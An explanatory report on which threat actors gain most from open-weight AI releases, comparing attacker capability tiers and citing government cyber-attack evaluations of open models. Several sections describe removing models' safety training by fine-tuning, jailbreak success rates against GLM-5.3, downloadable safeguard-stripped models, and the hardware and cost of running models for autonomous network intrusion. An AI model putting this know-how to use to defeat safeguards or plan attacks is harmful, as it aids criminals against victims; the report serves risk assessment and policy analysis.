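# Which attackers gain most from open-weight AI models

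## Open weights, closed access and how to measure an attacker's gain

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies including Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published such models, and researchers, businesses and hobbyists build on them. Criminals, terrorist groups and hostile governments can download the same files. How much each attacker gains depends on what it could have used had the developer kept the model to itself. A fraud gang that keeps losing its accounts with commercial AI services has fewer alternatives than an intelligence agency with its own AI laboratory.

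A model's parameters are called weights. They are the long series of numbers that determines what output the model produces from an input, such as a question, according to a 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce. Training sets these numbers by running the model through a vast quantity of examples, and it accounts for much of the cost of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so hostile states and criminals can use an open model without the resources to build one, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has pointed out.

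"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and many attach a restrictive license. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for example, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under terms that require certain larger businesses to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) credited the company for never calling the release open source. The license hardly matters here, since an attacker will ignore it.

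Closed access means using a model only through a service that its developer controls and can monitor, without receiving the weights. The service may be a chat application or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The developer can update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses all these options once the weights are published. A developer can also decline to sell access. Anthropic, for example, held its Mythos model back from general release over cybersecurity concerns.

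Developers can also move from closed access to open weights in stages. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered API access, and released the full weights only after safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. Staging allows time for testing and preparation, but once the weights are published, the model is as open as any other open-weight model.

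### What changes once the weights are public

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, named five properties that set open models apart from closed ones:

- Broader access. Developers struggle to enforce any limit on who may have the weights, as Meta found in March 2023 when its LLaMA 1 model leaked online. Lack of skill or computing power still keeps some people out.
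- Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their own, or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning can also strip out the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
- Local use. The model runs on the user's own hardware and no data goes back to the developer. Hospitals and banks want this for reasons of confidentiality, and so does anyone planning a crime.
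- No recall. A developer can ask websites to take the files down but cannot reach the copies people already have. The French company Mistral AI put out one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.
- Weak monitoring. By default the developer sees nothing of what users ask the model or what it answers.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. Users of closed models get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaking, and Tse and colleagues note that the fine-tuning services some closed providers sell can override a model's guardrails. Users of open models can also be monitored. On the day Willison wrote about Kimi K3, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering it from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot can't see what another company's customers do with the model, but that company knows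 which model it is serving and could monitor its use. An attacker who wants to avoid all monitoring has to self-host, which means running the model on hardware they own or rent. For the largest models, that takes serious equipment and expertise.

### Marginal risk

The five properties do not by themselves show that a release does harm. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed looking at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. They adapted their six-step method from threat modeling in computer security.

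1. Identify the threat: name the misuse, describe how an attacker would carry it out, and say who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist already, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add on top, given those risks and defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk, including by using the same models.
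6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers and defenders had long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails, and defenders had better access to their own systems. The paper's authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the job with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. The second case was fake sexual imagery of real people. Photoshop had made such pictures possible for years, and a single Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models still made the pictures much easier to produce, because someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share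 it with people who had no skill, and the software ran on an ordinary laptop. Here the authors found considerable marginal risk and no easy defense. Nobody can recall released weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not explain why the risks differed.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Those six studies had not, on their own, demonstrated an added risk.

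All of this dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL were typical open models. Today's open models are far stronger and trail the best closed models by months. The verdict on vulnerability detection is probably the most outdated. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk that year. The six steps do not depend on how good the models are, and people still use the idea behind them, but they have not produced an agreed answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

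Part of the problem is that the marginal risk framework doesn't measure each type of attacker's gain from a release separately. Its first step is to identify the attackers, and the paper notes that a lone hacker and a state-sponsored group have different methods and resources.

### An attacker's gain

Such a measure needs one more term. An actor's next-best access is the most useful AI it could obtain if the developer had not released the weights. The actor's gain from release is then a subtraction:

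*gain from release = value of the released weights to the actor − value of its next-best access*

Value here means what the actor can accomplish on a particular harmful task, after accounting for money, time and the risk of getting caught. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the actor doesn't use the weights, so its gain is zero.

Five alternatives compete to be next best.

- Ordinary closed access, with an account in good standing. This is enough for more than one might think, because many harmful projects consist largely of innocent-looking requests. Kapoor and colleagues made the point about software flaws: a security engineer and a burglar ask the model for the same thing.
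- Closed access that the actor gets by evading the rules, through stolen accounts, false identities or jailbreaks.
- An older open model. Since nobody can recall it, this option never gets worse.
- A model the actor trains itself, at a cost that runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for anything near the frontier.
- A copy of someone else's model. The actor might use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability, or it might steal the weights outright. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

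Below all of these sits the option of doing without AI and relying on search engines, ordinary software and human accomplices.

An attacker's gain from a release differs from uplift, which is how much using a model improves an actor's performance on a harmful task. Experimenters often measure uplift by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some task is 10% with only the internet and 30% with a new open model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. If a model the novice could already get would have raised the chance to 28%, the gain from release is two points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that assessments of a particular release's marginal risk could compare the new model with other available models instead of with the web.

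An attacker can gain from an open-weight model because the model is more capable than anything else within the attacker's reach. It can also gain because nobody refuses its requests, bans its account or records what it asked, even if the open model is not the better one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tests. An attacker who can use those frontier models freely has little reason to use K3, but one who cannot keep an account with their developers for more than a few days can still gain from it.

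How much an attacker gains by escaping a closed provider's monitoring depends on how well the provider polices its service. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, given how fallible API safeguards are. If a provider misses most abuse, attackers gain little by escaping its monitoring, and the case that they benefit greatly from weaker open models no longer holds.

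Two invented actors show how the subtraction works. The first is a small fraud crew that can send 10,000 tailored messages a month to potential victims. Messages written by the best closed model draw a reply 4% of the time, but the provider catches each stolen account after about 500 messages. The crew can find six accounts a month, so it sends 3,000 messages and gets 120 replies. It also has an older open model on a rented server. That model's messages draw a reply only 2% of the time, but the crew can send all 10,000 without interruption and get 200 replies, so the older model is its next-best access. If a developer then releases new weights that run on the same server and achieve 3%, the crew gets 300 replies, a gain of 100.

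The crew gains from the release even though the new model is worse per message than the closed one. If the provider had never caught the crew, 10,000 messages through the closed model would have brought 400 replies, and the release would have added nothing. Tighter policing would not change the figure of 100, because the crew had already stopped relying on closed access.

The second actor is a foreign intelligence service. A company in its own country supplies it with a strong model, which the service runs on its own machines with no outside monitoring. That model finds 40 exploitable software flaws a month, and the newly released weights would find 30. The service has the staff and hardware to get far more out of those weights than the fraud crew could, but it gains nothing on this task because its own model already finds more flaws. It might gain on another task. Bengio and colleagues mention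 that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a service with a good model of its own could still want the weights for that.

The crew's figures also show a limit of the measure. The later release gained the crew only 100 replies because an earlier one had already raised its total from 120 to 200. Together, the two releases raised it from 120 to 300, but an assessment that compares each new model only with the previous one would miss that combined gain of 180. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how every model in a series can look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The NTIA included already-released open models in its baseline, on the reasonable ground that restrictions work best on weights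 that are not yet out. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The attacker's real alternatives, including older open models, are the right comparison for judging who gains from a particular release, but the crew's total gain from open models is 180 replies.

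## How attackers are sorted by capability

Analysts group threat actors, meaning people, groups or states that might use a model to cause harm, into tiers with similar skill, money, staff, infrastructure and time. They do this because they can't work out separately how much each attacker gains from a release. Several sets of tiers are in use, and the same attacker can rank near the top of one and at the bottom of another.

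### RAND's five tiers

Much of this work uses a five-level scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American policy research organization, wrote it after interviewing 32 experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Tier | Staff | Budget | Time | Infrastructure | Typical operations |
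|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security experience | Up to $1,000 | Days | None at the start | Hobbyist hackers, or better ones attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Up to $10,000 | Weeks | A personal hacking setup | Lone professionals, or strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Months | Major attack infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
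| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast, with state help such as legal cover | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State-level, developed over decades | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

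The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a group with $100,000 to spend falls between the OC2 and OC3 ceilings. RAND described the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledged that it had combined several separate factors into one scale.

The tiers also describe operations, not organizations. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and a strong criminal group's attack on a target of little importance to it counts as OC2. To apply the tiers to actors, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

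RAND built the scale to judge who could steal a model's weights from the company that holds them. Its experts rated 38 methods of theft, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The study left out published models because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. It also assumed that stolen weights would be easy to use, requiring only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The tiers therefore don't measure an attacker's skill with AI models.

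These tiers misrank some attackers when applied to open weights. A disgruntled employee, for example, ranks at OC3 because of access to the company's systems, despite having far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. If the company publishes the weights, that access no longer gives the employee an advantage over anyone else.

The attackers who gain most from using a model may be bad at stealing one. In a safety policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects "low to medium resourced actors" to get the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but considers them unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level. That would help protect a closed model, but these actors can download an open-weight model without stealing it.

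Murray and colleagues nevertheless used RAND's tiers to study misuse. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by OC1 amateurs to espionage by OC5 states, with ransomware at OC3. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one kind of attack, and the team used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates in large numbers. The results did not consistently show AI helping weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, and the team advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

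That finding concerns uplift, not the gain from a release. The study assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, whether by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open one. Such an attacker gains nothing from the release of the same model's weights, so the study cannot show which tier benefits most from a release.

### Zhang's six attributes

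Zhang's taxonomy grades an attacker separately on six attributes. It is meant to make developers state which attacker a model test is supposed to represent before they run it.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs its own model. Advanced: builds automated workflows around models. Expert: changes the weights. Pioneer: makes breakthroughs |
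| Prior domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field, without AI) | Uninformed. Aware: can follow a protocol. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: works and solves problems alone. Authoritative: has mastered the field |
| Organizational capacity | Siloed: one to four people. Group: up to 12, with an informal leader. Specialized: up to 30, with defined roles. Structured: up to 100, with central command. Institutional: more than 100 |
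| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls. Dedicated: its own purpose-built resources. Extensive: large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000. Up to $50,000. Up to $1 million. Up to $10 million. Above that |
| Time horizon | Under a day. Up to a week. Up to a month. Up to six months. Longer |

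The grid allows 12,500 profiles, while RAND uses five tiers. Technical sophistication matters most for open weights. An attacker at the Basic tier can use an open model only if someone else hosts it, while an attacker at the Expert tier can remove the model's safety training.

The evidence for the tiers' money boundaries is stronger than the evidence for their time boundaries. Zhang based the money boundaries on what past attackers spent. A study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than what is now the $50,000 boundary. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin program. For the time boundaries, Zhang used planning times from 272 American terrorism cases and the number of days that hackers were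 inside a network before someone noticed, which had a median of 14 in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data covers preparation while the hacking data covers the attack itself.

Two examples show why the extra detail is useful. One is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone for months with almost no money but can use a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that has up to $1 million and rented infrastructure and works for no more than a week. Zhang argues that calling both "moderately capable" would hide differences that matter for testing. The graduate already knows the science, so testers should check whether the model helps with planning. The criminals know little about their targets, so testers should measure whether the model speeds up their research.

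The gang in the second example fits RAND's scale poorly because it belongs in OC3 by budget, in OC1 by time, and somewhere between OC2 and OC3 by headcount.

Zhang's placements are debatable, though. Zhang places the graduate in Intermediate, the tier for people who run their own models, but the graduate has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which sounds like Basic. The gang is placed in Dedicated, the tier for resources that the attacker owns and controls, even though it rents its infrastructure. An error of one tier matters here because the step from Basic to Intermediate separates attackers who depend on a host from those who can self-host.

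### The attackers in developers' safety policies

Zhang also looked at how AI developers describe the attackers they worry about. As of April 21, 2026, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the policies' sections on CBRN weapons and hacking.

Magic, a company developing AI for programming, gave the most specific description of an attacker. It imagined a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million of computing power, who would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon's moderately skilled hacker also had an undergraduate education, but Amazon's policy specified no budget or time. Meta wrote of "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" and Microsoft of "a well-resourced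 and expert actor". OpenAI referred in its policy to "professional hackers" and, elsewhere, to "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area.

Most of these labels are too vague to guide a test. Suppose a model completes a step of an attack once in fifty tries. Testers who allow it five tries will probably record a failure, while testers who allow a hundred will probably record a success. The realistic number depends on how much time and money the attacker has, which "well-resourced" does not specify. Two companies can also use the same label for different kinds of attackers and publish results that look comparable but are not.

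The developers best represented in the survey keep their weights closed. Zhang found that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not described publicly which attackers they had in mind, even though they cannot correct a misjudgment after release. Zhang suggests that this silence may reflect a lack of strategy, though a company may have analyzed likely attackers without publishing the results.

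### Tiers based on use of the weights

One open-weight developer, Z.AI, has published tiers of its own. They appear in the framework by Tse and colleagues, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese organization working on AI safety. The framework sorts people by what they can do with a model once they have downloaded it:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tricks.
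- Skilled developers have one machine suited to AI work and public tools for fine-tuning or editing a model. These include LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the full model and build agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

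Tse and colleagues think that well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The tiers don't specify budgets or headcounts, so two analysts could easily put the same group in different tiers.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created another set of attacker categories in 2024 for the misuse of AI in biology. As Zhang summarizes it, the scheme separates individuals from groups and rates each on four abilities: AI research, training foundation models (large general-purpose models), customizing existing models, and biological research. It is the only one of the four schemes that rates training and customizing models separately. This distinction matters for open-weight models because attackers can customize them without having to train a model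 first.

These schemes also rank the same skills in different orders. Tse and colleagues class someone who fine-tunes a model with LoRA on a single machine as a skilled developer, their second-lowest tier. Zhang classes anyone who changes weights as an Expert, the second-highest tier. Tse and colleagues rank building agents above simple fine-tuning, while Zhang ranks it below. Zhang's order looks dated, because public tools have made simple fine-tuning routine, and getting agents to work reliably through a long attack can take more engineering.

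### One ransomware group in four schemes

A ransomware group breaks into an organization's network, encrypts its files and demands payment. Suppose one such group has forty members and spends $4 million a year. It owns its servers, works for months on a large victim and is very good at breaking into corporate networks. Its members use chatbots, but none has run a model on the group's own machines. Then it hires one engineer who can fine-tune an open model with public tools.

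| Scheme | The group at first | After it hires the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | OC3, the middle tier | No change |
| Zhang | Technical sophistication Basic; domain knowledge Skilled; organization Structured; infrastructure Dedicated; money $1–10 million; time one to six months | Technical sophistication rises to Expert; the rest stays the same |
| Tse and colleagues | Ordinary users, the bottom tier | Skilled developers |
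| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A group, low on all four abilities | Higher on customizing models |

Before the hire, the group is in the lowest of Tse and colleagues' tiers, even though it is a formidable criminal organization. The hire does not change its rank on RAND's scale, although the group can now do much more with open weights. The biological scheme does not account for the group's main strength, breaking into networks.

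The tiers also don't match on budget. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware group, in the $1–10 million tier. RAND's ceiling for OC4, the tier for intelligence agencies, is also $10 million, but both RAND and Murray and colleagues would put a group like Conti in OC3. Most of the mismatch arises because RAND counts spending on a single operation, while the $6 million Zhang cites for Conti covers a year of salaries, tools and services.

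RAND's tier gives a rough idea of how much damage the group could do, and the tiers by Tse and colleagues show how much of an open model's ability it could use without help. Judging how much the group gains from a model's release requires both, plus an estimate of the best alternative it could otherwise use, which none of the four schemes includes. The term "moderately resourced" is especially ambiguous, since it could mean an OC3 syndicate, someone with $50,000, or the "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in Anthropic's policy.

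### Intent, risk and bought skills

Capability tiers leave out what an attacker wants. Zhang restricted the taxonomy to capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. Murray and colleagues considered intent as a separate dimension but dropped it, reasoning that the type of actor and the method of attack reveal it. That works for ransomware, where the aim is nearly always money, but less well for a skilled team inside a power company's network, which might want a ransom, a blackout or a foothold for later. Intent also affects how many attackers there are, since most people with the skill to do serious harm never try. Murray and colleagues capture some of this by estimating the number of attackers and how often each one attacks.

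Zhang's six attributes also omit tolerance of risk, which directly affects how much an attacker gains from open weights. Suppose two fraud crews have identical profiles on all six. One sees a banned account as a nuisance and works from a country that does not extradite its citizens. The other works from a city where the police would act on a tip from an AI provider. The second crew has much more to gain from a model it can use without leaving records with anyone else, even if its fraud brings in no more money. When RAND's experts rated each method of theft, they considered whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and danger. But they gave each tier one rating per method, for its most capable member, so the ratings don't distinguish cautious from reckless attackers within a tier.

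Attackers can also buy skills they lack. Zhang treats this as part of financial capacity, which covers spending on staff, hacking tools and outside services. An attacker with money still needs a seller, and criminals do sell each other access. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one OC2 attack begins with bought login credentials, and another involves initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell access to buyers that can include OC3 gangs.

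Weaker actors can also sell to stronger ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the computing power or staff to use a stolen AI technique could sell it to someone who has both. With open weights, the recipient may not have to pay, because a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. The ransomware group might then never need to hire its engineer. Tse and colleagues consider such links between tiers more important than any single tier.

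## What open models can do and what it takes to run them

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 can break into a small, weakly defended computer network on their own, though not reliably. Closed models could do this several months earlier, and they succeed more often. The open lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. An attacker who can't keep an account with a closed provider has to wait roughly that long for a new ability. After that, the attacker still needs a machine that can run the model, or someone else willing to run it.

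### The open lag in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tests as older closed models to find which closed models performed about as well.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with up to ten years, and eight for experts with more. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well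 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other main test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new.

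AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which lagged further on the network.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would be harder to attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also left open whether they would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April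 2026.

Later the same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never turned one into an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20.

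The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less out of those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August, through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once without refusing anything, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is generous, but it may suit an attacker who can keep trying.

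AsiaOne reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, got six to seven months using a combined index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The choice of tests matters because a model can be close to the frontier in writing exploits and still be far behind in carrying out a whole attack.

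AISI's newest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that open models' lag behind closed ones had broadly held while their hacking ability had risen. This largely settles the question AISI left open in July, since an open model matched June's closed frontier within about five months.

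### General ability

Measures of general ability put the lag in a similar range. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

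These figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The difference is probably because developers can train for public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not for questions they have never seen. The post's figures may be out of date.

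Many attackers could never use a restricted model such as Mythos, so comparing open models with the best closed model is also the wrong way to judge what these attackers gain. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. By publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.AI gave groups such as fraud gangs most of Mythos's ability to produce exploits, regardless of how far GLM-5.3 trailed on other tests.

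### What a run costs

Using an open model through a hosting company is cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

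Completing an attack costs more than running a single short task. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Working exploits for six Firefox releases cost roughly $1,000 each.

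At such prices, even an amateur in RAND's lowest tier, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford many attempts. Self-hosting a large model would also hide the attacker's activity from hosting companies, but it costs far more.

### What a user must supply

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the processors. Developers usually store each weight in 16 or 8 bits, and at 8 bits, a billion weights take up a gigabyte. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says that running a model takes around 20% more memory than the weights alone. Long inputs can add to this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, needs another 123 gigabytes to handle the longest text it accepts.

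The memory requirement determines the hardware. Small models run on an ordinary computer, while large ones need specialized chips called GPUs. Solaiman and colleagues gave early 2025 prices for two common Nvidia GPUs, about $25,000 for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and $32,000 for an H200 with 141 gigabytes. The table applies these prices and the 20% rule to three models. The figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are estimates based on its size, reported as 3 trillion weights in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

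| Model | Weights | Memory needed at 8 bits | Hardware | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | About 10 GB | A personal computer | None beyond the computer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 490 GB | 8 H100s | $200,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | About 3,600 GB | 26 H200s | $832,000 |

Servers, electricity and cooling cost extra. Users can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, though this lowers its quality somewhat. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 1,800 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H200s would hold that, but these chips usually come eight to a server, so a buyer would probably buy 16, for $512,000. GLM-5.2 is smaller and runs on eight H200s, which would cost $256,000 at the same price.

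Fine-tuning a model can take much more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 terabytes, eight times as much as its weights occupy at 8 bits. Methods such as LoRA need less memory but sometimes produce weaker results.

Few attackers need to buy any of this, because they can rent GPUs by the hour. Rental prices fluctuate, so the figures here use an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour. One chip, more than enough for the small DeepSeek model, would cost $72 a day. Sixteen chips for the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $1,152 a day, or about $8,100 a week. A lone professional in RAND's second tier, with up to $10,000, could therefore rent one of the world's strongest open models for a week but could not come close to buying the hardware. Buying would pay off only after about 15 months of constant use. However, renting could expose a criminal, because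 the cloud company has a customer account and a payment to trace.

The user also needs a program that loads the weights onto the chips and answers requests. For the model to act as well as answer questions, the user needs a second program, often called a harness, which runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. AISI's December tests used a harness with Kali Linux, a free collection of security tools. Free software exists for all of this, and with it someone with little technical knowledge can install a chat program and a small model at home.

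Large models take more skill to run. Someone has to spread the weights over many chips, keep the system running and make it reasonably fast. Harnesses also need adjusting before a model can work for hours without getting stuck. The attacker needs some knowledge of the crime itself, too. The Last Ones begins with the attacker already inside the network, so a real attacker would first have to steal or buy that access. They would also have to choose the victim and turn the break-in into money.

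The models that are cheap to run are therefore mostly not the dangerous ones. AISI's results come from models that need a rack of expensive chips, so they don't show that a model on a laptop could do the same.

### Removing the safeguards and passing the model on

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models it had tested. It added that users who self-host a model can still get around its safeguards by changing the model itself.

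In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Attackers who lack the skill to remove safeguards can download a model that someone else has already modified. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, reported that in July Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That count is a poor guide to how many are dangerous, because it can include several versions of the same model and models too weak to help a hacker much.

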